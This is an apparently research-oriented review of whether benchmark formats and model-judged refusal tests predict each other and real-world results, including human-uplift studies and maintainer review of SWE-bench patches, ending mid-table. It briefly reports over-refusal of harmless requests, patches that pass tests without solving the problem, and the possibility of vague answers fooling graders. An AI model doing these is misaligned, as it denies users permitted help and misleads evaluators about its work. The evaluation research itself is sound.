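All the model-judged benchmarks in this analysis are refusal tests, so they differ from the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks in what they test as well as how they are scored. Only one refusal test, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, was scored without a model judge.

The paper's lists put 20 benchmarks under the three concepts, nine of them model-judged. They form 190 pairs. If all 20 entered the analysis, the pairs divide as follows:

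| | Same concept | Different concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both model-judged, or neither | 65 | 26 |
| Only one model-judged | 9 | 90 |

In 155 of the 190 pairs, the two benchmarks share both concept and format or neither, so these pairs cannot show whether concept or format is responsible for similar rankings. All nine pairs with the same concept but different scoring involve the multiple-choice SG-Bench test, so the evidence about refusal in different formats depends heavily on one benchmark.

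SG-Bench asks models to choose the right one of two options, which is a different behaviour from declining a request. Its rankings could differ from those of other refusal tests for that reason alone. SG-Bench's rankings correlated at about 0.5 with those on two reasoning benchmarks, but the researchers predicted results on individual questions noticeably better when they treated SG-Bench and each reasoning benchmark as measuring separate abilities.

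General ability may also be mistaken for a format effect. More capable models tend to do better on most reasoning and comprehension tests, but they don't necessarily refuse harmful requests more often. Ten of the 11 benchmarks without a model judge are reasoning or comprehension tests. If scores on these tests agree because they all depend on general ability, much of that agreement is attributed to the shared lack of a judge in the two-way comparison. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of different concepts don't account for a general ability factor.

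The concept labels are also less exact than the format labels. A researcher can easily tell whether a benchmark uses a model judge, but has to decide whether it measures reasoning or comprehension. Among the capability benchmarks other than summarization, pairs with the same concept label agreed no more closely than pairs with different ones. Labels that distinguish abilities this poorly would get a small coefficient even if the abilities mattered a lot.

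In the paper, models that refused more harmful requests usually did worse on tests of *over-refusal*, the tendency to decline harmless requests. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, even though all the over-refusal tests and nearly all the refusal tests used free response with a model judge. This is a further reason to doubt that model judging alone makes rankings similar. The paper's format analysis left out over-refusal, and including it would probably have reduced the estimated effect of a shared format.

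Desai and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge or the age of the models explained the result. When they replaced the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.3 70B on the benchmarks where they had verdicts from both, the difference between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The difference was also positive in both age groups, at 0.43 for models released before October 2024 and 0.84 for those released later. One judge or a group of outdated models is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. These checks can't separate the effect of scoring from that of content, because the benchmarks remained the same.

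A comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to the design that Campbell and Fiske proposed, because several of these benchmarks measure both gender and racial bias. If they measured both well, models' ranking for gender bias on BBQ should be closer to their ranking for gender bias on another benchmark than to their ranking for racial bias on BBQ. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between different biases on the same benchmark than between the same bias on different benchmarks.

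This is stronger evidence that a benchmark's design affects rankings, but it concerns the whole design and not just the answer format. Two parts of BBQ share a style of question and a definition of bias as well as an answer format. Models that avoid one kind of stereotype may avoid others too, so some of the agreement within a benchmark could reflect real behaviour.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, also illustrates the problem with concept labels. Its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one example, a passage says that two people often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. A model may wrongly name the man because of a stereotype or because it fails to notice that the passage doesn't give the answer.

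### Rankings that didn't match HELM

Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both projects included. The average correlation was 0.25 on four free-response benchmarks scored by exact match and 0.74 on the other ten. The researchers removed the four free-response benchmarks from their main analyses.

The four benchmarks show how a scoring rule can turn a test of ability into a test of following instructions. On one, Llama 2 70B produced no answer that the program could score. Another told models to answer in one word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

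HELM gave models solved examples, which showed them the expected form of the answer, while Desai and colleagues gave only instructions. The two projects also used different randomness settings for the responses. Both projects tested Llama 2 models, but HELM used the base versions and Desai and colleagues used the chat versions.

With only three models and no ties, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. It is 1 if the orders match and 0.5 if one pair of neighbours has swapped. The difference between 0.25 and 0.74 is also partly a result of how the benchmarks were selected, because the researchers removed free-response benchmarks precisely when the order of the three models differed from HELM's.

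The multiple-choice rankings didn't match perfectly either. Four of the ten benchmarks the researchers kept were free-response tests that reproduced HELM's order, apart from one tie. The other six were multiple-choice, and they must have averaged only about 0.6 for all ten to average 0.74. Scores on most of these six stayed close to HELM's, though, so some of the models that changed places may have had similar scores.

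Removing the four benchmarks was reasonable because their scores were poor measures of ability, but it also removed the free-response tests whose scoring had distorted the rankings most. This probably made multiple choice and exactly scored free response look more alike in the later analysis than they would in an ordinary collection of benchmarks.

### Models with a general ability factor

*Factor models* describe many test scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. They could help separate general ability from the effect of a test's format. Two recent studies applied them to benchmark results, but neither separated the two.

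Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. They analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions. In their model, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

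A single ability explained most of the pattern. The subject labels accounted for 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data with only one underlying ability. Evidence of separate abilities would have required a figure above 4.2%. Further simulations showed that the study could have detected clearly distinct abilities but might have missed small differences. But rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than a single ability would predict.

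The scores were very consistent, with an estimated split-half reliability of 0.96. Between two tests that reliable, a correlation of 0.80 would rise only to 0.83 after correcting for unreliability, so random variation between questions could hardly explain a large gap between formats. But splitting one test in half doesn't show how much scores would change with different wording or layout. The questions were also much less informative about the strongest models, so the 0.96 overstates how well the test distinguishes between them.

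The single ability may partly reflect the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applied standard factor models to results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. The thesis argues that methods developed for people don't account for size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. In its own model, size influences a set of abilities, which influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the results better than a standard factor model, and its estimates of ability predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than those from a method based on scaling laws.

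An invented example shows why size matters when comparing formats. Suppose scores on a multiple-choice benchmark and a free-response benchmark each correlate at 0.8 with model size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the benchmarks. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the correlation among models of the same size is only

(0.70 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.17

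A correlation of 0.70 across all models could therefore be of little help to someone choosing between two models of the same size.

Humanity's Last Exam could support a more direct test of format. About 24% of its questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer. If both formats cover enough of the same subjects, researchers could fill in a table like Campbell and Fiske's and estimate a format effect separately from general ability. The two formats would still use different questions, though, and Rodriguez found lower correlations when the questions differed, even for people.

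## Studies of people using or reviewing a model's work

A model's score when tested alone may not predict the result when a person uses or reviews its work. Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, a patient's question to a medical chatbot has no answer options, and the patient also has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the reply. In other settings a person only judges the finished work, as when the maintainer of a software project decides whether to accept a model's code.

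If a model does well alone but people get poor results with it, the loss can arise in several places:

- **The user's question** may leave out information that a test would have supplied.
- **The model's answer** may be wrong or unclear even though the question was adequate.
- **The user's reading of the answer** may go wrong, so that the user overlooks or rejects good advice.
- **The standard of success** may be stricter than the one in the test.

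Researchers can't tell from the assisted score alone which of these factors is responsible. They also need the conversations, or a comparison that changes only one factor.

### Medical advice for members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named in their own words the conditions they thought relevant. One group of doctors had agreed on the best level of care for each scenario, and another group had listed the relevant conditions.

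The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the best level of care, alone |
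|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the best level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the best level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in about 69% when they relied on what a participant wrote (the table's middle column). The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants included one in their answer at most about half the time.

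In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. A patient has to choose one option, whereas expert graders may accept an answer that covers every reasonable one, as some did in ClinEdge.

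Good advice can also be hard to find within an answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice for patients, describes a reply to a dizzy user that contained relevant medical information but asked for more details, the one necessary step, only at the end.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap on conditions. A response counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Models answering alone may have named more. The level of care had only one correct answer, and the gap there was much smaller, roughly 13 points, and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

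The experiment shows that a model's accuracy with a complete description can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points on the level of care when the models were tested alone, yet people using either model did not do significantly better than the control group. The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario instead of worrying about their own health. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms or give clearer advice.

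### Did medical exam questions predict the results?

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They picked questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The model's exam score was higher than participants' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their success rate at choosing the level of care in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%.

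Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, but this is weaker evidence. Some scenarios had few matching exam questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one more correct answer would raise its score by 17 points. Random error of that size would hide a moderate correlation. Three models are also too few to show whether models with higher exam scores help people more.

Some of the difference between a model's exam score and its results in real use comes from the exam's format, not from the user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares ways of asking newer models how urgently a patient needs care. One of its constrained prompts tells the model to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a clarifying question first. Five models averaged 63.6% with constrained prompts and 70.1% with more natural messages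 about the same cases. No patients took part, so a tester who compared the constrained score with patients' results would have mistaken some of the format's effect for an effect of the patients.

### The same questions with and without a user

MedQA and the medical scenarios covered the same conditions but used different questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem in *ChatBench* by using the same questions for models and people. They compared how well models answered the questions alone with how well people answered them after talking to a model. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The main study had 650 participants, who used either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

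The researchers tested the models alone in two main ways. In the letter-only test, the model could return only a letter. In the free-text test, it received the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o identified which option its answer had chosen. Letter-only scores differed from the scores of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10, so letting the model answer freely removed about half of the measured difference.

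On individual questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Random variation alone can't explain a figure this low. Chang and colleagues calculated that the observed correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been exactly as accurate as the model on every question.

The difference between the two models also shrank. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but its users led Llama's by only 9 points, or 5 if the users had tried the question themselves first. The ranking stayed the same, but someone using the models' solo scores to decide whether the larger model was worth its cost would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

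To find out why people lost some of GPT-4o's advantage, the researchers examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these participants did not closely repeat the question in their first message, and many asked a related question that left out something important. In this study the loss came mainly from what participants asked, whereas in the medical study more of it came after the model had made a useful suggestion. One likely reason is that a mathematics question has a single answer, which is easy to copy once the model has given it, while the medical models offered several possibilities.

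Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% of questions but better on 44%. People using GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to correct, did worse than the model alone on 57% and better on 15%. Both models helped people more often than they misled them. Among participants who first answered on their own, 54% of wrong answers became right after the conversation and 10% of right answers became wrong.

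### Replacing people with simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the best level of care in 57.3%.

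The simulated patients' scores also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. Among users of GPT-4o, real participants scored only about 3 points higher at choosing the level of care on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated for all three models. Simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

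Training a simulator on real conversations helps, but perhaps not enough to justify the effort. Chang and colleagues tested several methods of predicting users' accuracy on individual questions left out of the training data. The table shows how each method's predictions correlated with real users' results.

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
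| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted users' results less well than the model's free answers to the question did. For Llama, even the trained simulator predicted them only slightly better than the free answers.

Simulated users are also common in tests of agents, such as τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 of these tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, which raised agents' success rates above those with real people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately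 difficult retail tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so lowering every score would not correct the error. Changing the model that played the user also changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

### Written biology tests and laboratory work

In the medical and MMLU studies, people only had to give an answer. Laboratory work also requires them to carry out a procedure by hand. Models already do well on written biology tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test of practical troubleshooting.

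*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from three companies. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff assessed the results without knowing each person's group. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

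Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.25 to more than 2.5.

The researchers had planned for much higher rates, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without in a survey. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which many people would consider an important effect, but at the observed rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

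The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a harmful effect, no effect and a large benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. People with language models also got further through the tasks on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, they were more likely to complete the step than people without them.

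The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out that high scores on written tests predict practical help, because the interval is wide and everyone in the model group could use any of the leading models and switch between them. To test the prediction directly, researchers would need to give people models with different written scores and see whether those with higher-scoring models achieved more.

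The trial also doesn't show how much each possible cause contributed. On one task, the models often gave incorrect details. On others, beginners may not have known what to ask, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Written tests don't measure manual skill, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check this.

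Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer benefit when beginners worked on written questions and computer-based biology tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

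Even on these tasks, people using models often did worse than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice biology benchmark, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while beginners using models scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted beginners scored higher, at 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model. That exception may be weak evidence that collaboration helped, because a few participants had found the exam's questions online.

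Beginners gained a lot on written tasks but had no clear gain in the laboratory, which fits the idea that practical work requires more than written tests measure. The two studies used different people and tasks, though, so this isn't a paired comparison. The laboratory trial covers only models available by August 2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months, and cautions that nobody yet knows whether their results overestimate or underestimate effects outside the study.

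### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Sometimes the model does all the work and a person only decides whether it is good enough. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, counts a model's code as correct if it passes automated tests. Maintainers, who decide what code a project accepts, also consider whether the code is clear and follows the project's conventions.

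METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review code changes (patches) for 95 of the problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and decided whether to accept each one or ask for changes. They were not told whether a model or a person had written each patch.

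To find out how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the pass rate on the automated tests, and the unadjusted rate averaged 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of a model's patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. Item transfer from passing the tests to acceptance was therefore about 39%, compared with 68% for the human patches, all of which passed the tests.

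The size of the adjusted gap depends on the 68%, which is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. If the true figure were 55% or 81%, both plausible with so small a sample, the gap would still be substantial, at about 16 or 30 points respectively.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, the assumption was wrong for only one of 27 problems, but METR had not chosen those problems at random. OpenAI describes a benchmark problem whose tests require a function with a particular name, although a valid solution doesn't need a function with that name. Such tests reject good code, and if they are common, the real gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

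The maintainers' stricter standard explains only part of the gap. They rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. But they also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. Those patches had passed the tests despite failing at what the benchmark is meant to measure.

The choice of standard may also affect rankings. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 came second of the five models by the automated tests, with 39 minutes, but tied for last by maintainers' decisions, with 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but it also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

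The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and better instructions or a round of feedback might have closed much of the gap. The maintainers also reviewed old problems without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Benchmark designers can test some of the maintainers' requirements automatically. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes requirements from real code reviews, such as not changing a part of the program that other software relies on, and tests them separately from whether the code works. Each problem comes with one patch that works but violates the requirement and another that works and meets it. A model that fails only the requirement tests has solved the problem in a way that the reviewer would not accept.

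## How to build an evaluation in several formats

How well one format predicts another varies a lot between models and kinds of question, so a tester with a particular use in mind will usually have to measure it. That takes paired items, grading that treats the formats alike, and an analysis that separates the effect of the format from chance. Liu and colleagues built a four-format dataset from six multiple-choice benchmarks, two in Chinese and four in English. It is a good example to follow because their paper documents almost every step.

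### Start from the intended use

Before choosing questions, the tester should write down what the model will receive in use, what it will return, and which decision the score will inform. For a hospital that wants to know how a model answers patients, the target format is a free response to a message in a patient's own words. A cheaper format may be enough if the hospital only needs to rank models, not estimate an error rate.

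The evaluation should include the target format and at least one format that costs less to run and might replace it. Changing one part of the format at a time makes a gap in scores easier to explain. For example, a multiple-choice test that allows only a letter shows the model the options and gives it no room for reasoning. Either difference could explain a gap between that test and a free-response test with room for reasoning. Adding a multiple-choice version with room for reasoning, or one that shows the options only after the model has answered, helps to separate the two effects.

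The tester should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter. A test can support or refute the claim that two formats agree to within five points, but a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in a model's behaviour, sets such bounds in advance. It also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. Someone comparing formats can run the same check on two runs of one format.

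### Screening the questions

Liu and colleagues had four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) judge whether each multiple-choice question would also work as a true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open question. They told the models to reject questions with options such as "all of the above" and questions that ask for the "best" answer or "main reason" without a clear standard. They kept a question if at least three of the four models approved it. This step removed 62% of the questions, and later checks left 15% of the original 80,694.

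Human screening also removes many questions. At the rates that Chandak and colleagues report, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro questions would pass both a model's screening and the human check. Only people screened GPQA Diamond, and they kept 64% of its questions.

Screening favours questions with short, definite answers, and so favours science and mathematics. The gap between formats on the remaining questions may therefore be quite different from the gap on questions of judgement.

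A tester can check for this by comparing the model's multiple-choice scores on the kept and removed questions. If law made up 10% of the original test and 4% of the final one, counting each law question 2.5 times would restore the balance of subjects. But the remaining law questions would still be the unusual ones with a single short answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest writing more specific questions from the start, or giving the grader a list of acceptable answers when there are several.

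Screening also shouldn't depend on how the tested models answer. Keeping only questions that models get right in one format and wrong in another would create a large format effect by selection alone.

### Writing and checking the versions

For each question that passed the screening, Liu and colleagues wanted three differently worded versions in each of the four formats, or 12 in all. One of the four models, chosen at random, wrote each version, and two others reviewed it. If the reviewers disagreed, the fourth model decided. If three attempts at any one version failed, the researchers dropped the whole question.

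This rule explains much of the drop from 30,669 questions to 11,842. If versions failed independently and each had a 92% chance of success, all 12 versions would succeed for only about 37% of questions (0.92¹²), which would be enough to cause the drop. A project that needs fewer versions of each question will lose fewer questions.

The multiple-choice versions shuffled the options, with the correct answers spread roughly evenly over the letters. About half of the true/false versions stated the correct option, and the rest stated one of the wrong options. A model therefore could not gain an advantage by favouring "A" or "true". All versions of a question went into the same set, either training or test, so that no model could practise on a test question in another format.

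Three people then checked a sample of the rewritten questions.

| Criterion | Average approval | All three approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 97.83% | 93.88% |
| Same answer | 91.67% | 81.12% |
| Understandable on its own | 90.67% | 73.47% |
| Clear and natural | 99.67% | 98.98% |
| Possible to grade | 98.83% | 96.43% |

The paper calls these rewrites high quality, but the second row is a problem for a study of formats. If a rewrite changes the correct answer but the answer key stays the same, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong in that format only, which looks exactly like a format effect.

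As a rough calculation, suppose 8.33% of versions have the wrong answer in the key, and a model has to get two of the three wordings right to solve a question in a format. If the faults are independent, at least two of the three wordings will be faulty about 2% of the time, so a model that knows everything would fail about 8% of questions in at least one of the four formats. If a fault usually affects all three wordings, because the original question was ambiguous, the figure could be as high as 29%.

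Faults of this kind could explain most of the failures of a model that solves 85% of questions in all four formats, but they can't explain most of the failures of a small model that solves only 12%.

Testers should therefore have people check a random sample from each format separately. If 5% of free-response versions were faulty but only 1% of multiple-choice versions were, that difference alone could produce a gap of up to four points between the scores. The checks should include some questions on which the model got the same result in both formats, because checking only those with different results would remove faults that widen the gap and leave those that hide it.

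### Adding tasks that use the same facts later

A test of memory needs another kind of pair, in which one version asks for a fact and the other requires the model to use it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses a method that testers can adapt, testing each fact in a short question and again as part of a longer query. It measures agreement as the share of facts that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. A model that gets everything wrong would score 100%, so a tester should also report how often both answers were right.

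The longer query still asks for the fact, so it doesn't test delayed use. Suppose instead that a user says early in a conversation that the team meets on Thursdays. The tester can make four versions of the item:

| Version | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The conversation, then "What day does the team meet?" | Whether the model can state the fact |
| Delayed use | The conversation, then "Which day should I send a reminder, if it has to go out the day before the team meeting?" | Whether the model uses the fact |
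| Fact supplied | The same request with the meeting day stated beside it | Whether the model can do the task at all |
| Fact missing | The same request after a conversation that never mentions the day | How often the model succeeds by luck |

The correct answer to the request is Wednesday. The direct question and the request should go into separate copies of the conversation, because asking the question first would bring up the meeting again before the request. The text between the fact and the question or request should be the same in both copies.

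Varying the fact between copies also helps. If the team meets on Thursdays in some copies and on Mondays in others, a model that always suggests Wednesday will pass the first set and fail the second. Varying the fact matters even more when a generally cautious reply could pass, such as a recipe that warns everyone about nuts.

Recall can predict use only if the model sometimes fails the direct question. A pilot with texts of different lengths can show the length at which the model starts to fail.

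### Grading the formats alike

In Liu and colleagues' dataset, a program extracted the letter or the true/false verdict from the model's response. Three model judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) handled unclear responses and graded all fill-in-the-blank and open answers. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and the majority decided the grade. On a sample of 200 responses, the automatic grades agreed with human graders 95.33% of the time.

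An overall figure like this can hide a difference between formats. If nearly all the errors were correct free-response answers that the judges rejected, free response would look harder than it is. Evaluators should therefore report the errors found in the human check for each format, and count wrongly accepted answers separately from wrongly rejected ones. They can also replace the chosen letter with the text of that option and send it to the same grader as the free responses, so that both formats are graded by the same standard.

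Checking by hand is slow but feasible. Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question, including grading one response, so one person could do 500 in a little over eight hours. They spent about five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, which had four responses to grade.

Answer matching agreed closely with human graders in Chandak and colleagues' experiments, but it works only when a reference answer covers the correct responses. For summaries, translations and proofs, a judge with a rubric is usually more suitable, and testers can run code to see whether it works. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside the answer-matching scores, so that testers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the automatic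 grader.

### Counting questions solved in any format or in all of them

With more than two formats, a table of scores doesn't show whether a model solves the same questions in each. Liu and colleagues summarise this with three figures:

any-format success = questions solved in at least one format / all questions

all-format success = questions solved in all four formats / all questions

cross-format robustness = all-format success / any-format success

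GLM4-9B answered 76.69% of questions correctly in at least one format and 12.08% correctly in every format. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a robustness score of 15.75%, which the paper interprets as the model's consistency on questions it is capable of answering.

The weakness of this measure is that its denominator can include questions a model solved in one format by guessing. A model that guesses at random on three true/false statements gets at least two right half the time. A model that always answers "true" does equally well if each statement is independently as likely to be true as false. Random guessing on three multiple-choice wordings with four options each gets at least two right about 16% of the time. A model guessing at random would therefore "solve" about 58% of questions in at least one of the two formats.

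Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and gives them correctly in every format. It guesses on the other 80%, and its guesses are never right in the open or fill-in-the-blank formats. Its all-format success is 20%, its any-format success is 66%, and its robustness is only 30%, although it never missed a question it knew.

One remedy is to leave true/false out of the denominator. Another is to require all three true/false answers to be right, which reduces the chance of passing by guessing to 12.5%. Item transfer between each pair of formats is more informative than either remedy if the tester also reports the base rates.

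GLM4-9B's scores limit the possible values of some of these transfers. The model solved 47.69% of questions in multiple choice, 24.78% as fill-in-the-blank questions, and 12.08% in every format. Its item transfer from multiple choice to fill-in-the-blank, the share of questions solved in the first format that it also solved in the second, must therefore be between 25% and 52%.

### Training on one format or on several

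Liu and colleagues used their dataset mainly to test whether training could make models more consistent. They trained several versions of GLM4-9B on the same source questions. They trained one version on every question in all four formats, and two others on 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only in multiple choice. They chose the 30% at random for one of these two versions, and for the other they used the questions on which the original model's results had varied most between formats. They trained a fourth version only on multiple choice, with as many training examples as the 30% mixtures.

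| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open | Any format | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 62.55% | 24.78% | 26.60% | 76.69% | 12.08% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.65% | 77.47% | 32.53% | 34.21% | 92.22% | 19.61% |
| 30% in four formats, random | 51.56% | 73.92% | 27.98% | 30.66% | 90.41% | 16.95% |
| 30% in four formats, selected | 51.11% | 73.92% | 28.42% | 30.71% | 90.15% | 17.75% |
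| Multiple choice only | 53.20% | 63.54% | 22.61% | 26.57% | 81.57% | 12.09% |

The last row matters most for predicting one format's score from another. Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, the largest gain in that format, but open answers didn't improve and fill-in-the-blank answers got slightly worse. A tester who saw only the multiple-choice results would wrongly conclude that the model had improved at answering these questions in general. A multiple-choice score is therefore harder to interpret if the developer has trained the model on that format.

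The paper also reports that this training slightly reduced robustness, the ratio of all-format success to any-format success, from 15.75% to 14.82%. The ratio fell only because any-format success rose while all-format success stayed the same.

Training in four formats raised all-format success by 7.5 points, far more than chance would explain on a test of 2,366 questions. All-format success cannot exceed the fill-in-the-blank score, and it rose from 49% to 60% of that score. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with all-format success of 6.7% before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.4% after training in all four formats.

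It is much less certain whether the selected questions work better than random ones. The difference of 0.8 points for GLM4-9B is about 19 test questions, and random selection gave the best result among the partial mixtures for Llama.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to this dataset. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, training in four formats raised GLM4-9B's score on open questions by only 1.2 points, compared with 7.6 on this dataset's own test questions. The model may have learned partly how this dataset's questions are worded and what kind of answer they require. Size made a larger difference than training. GLM4-32B, a bigger model from the same family, solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats without this training.

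### A worked analysis of 500 questions

The following example uses invented results for one model that answered 500 questions in multiple choice and in free response.

| | Correct in free response | Wrong in free response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
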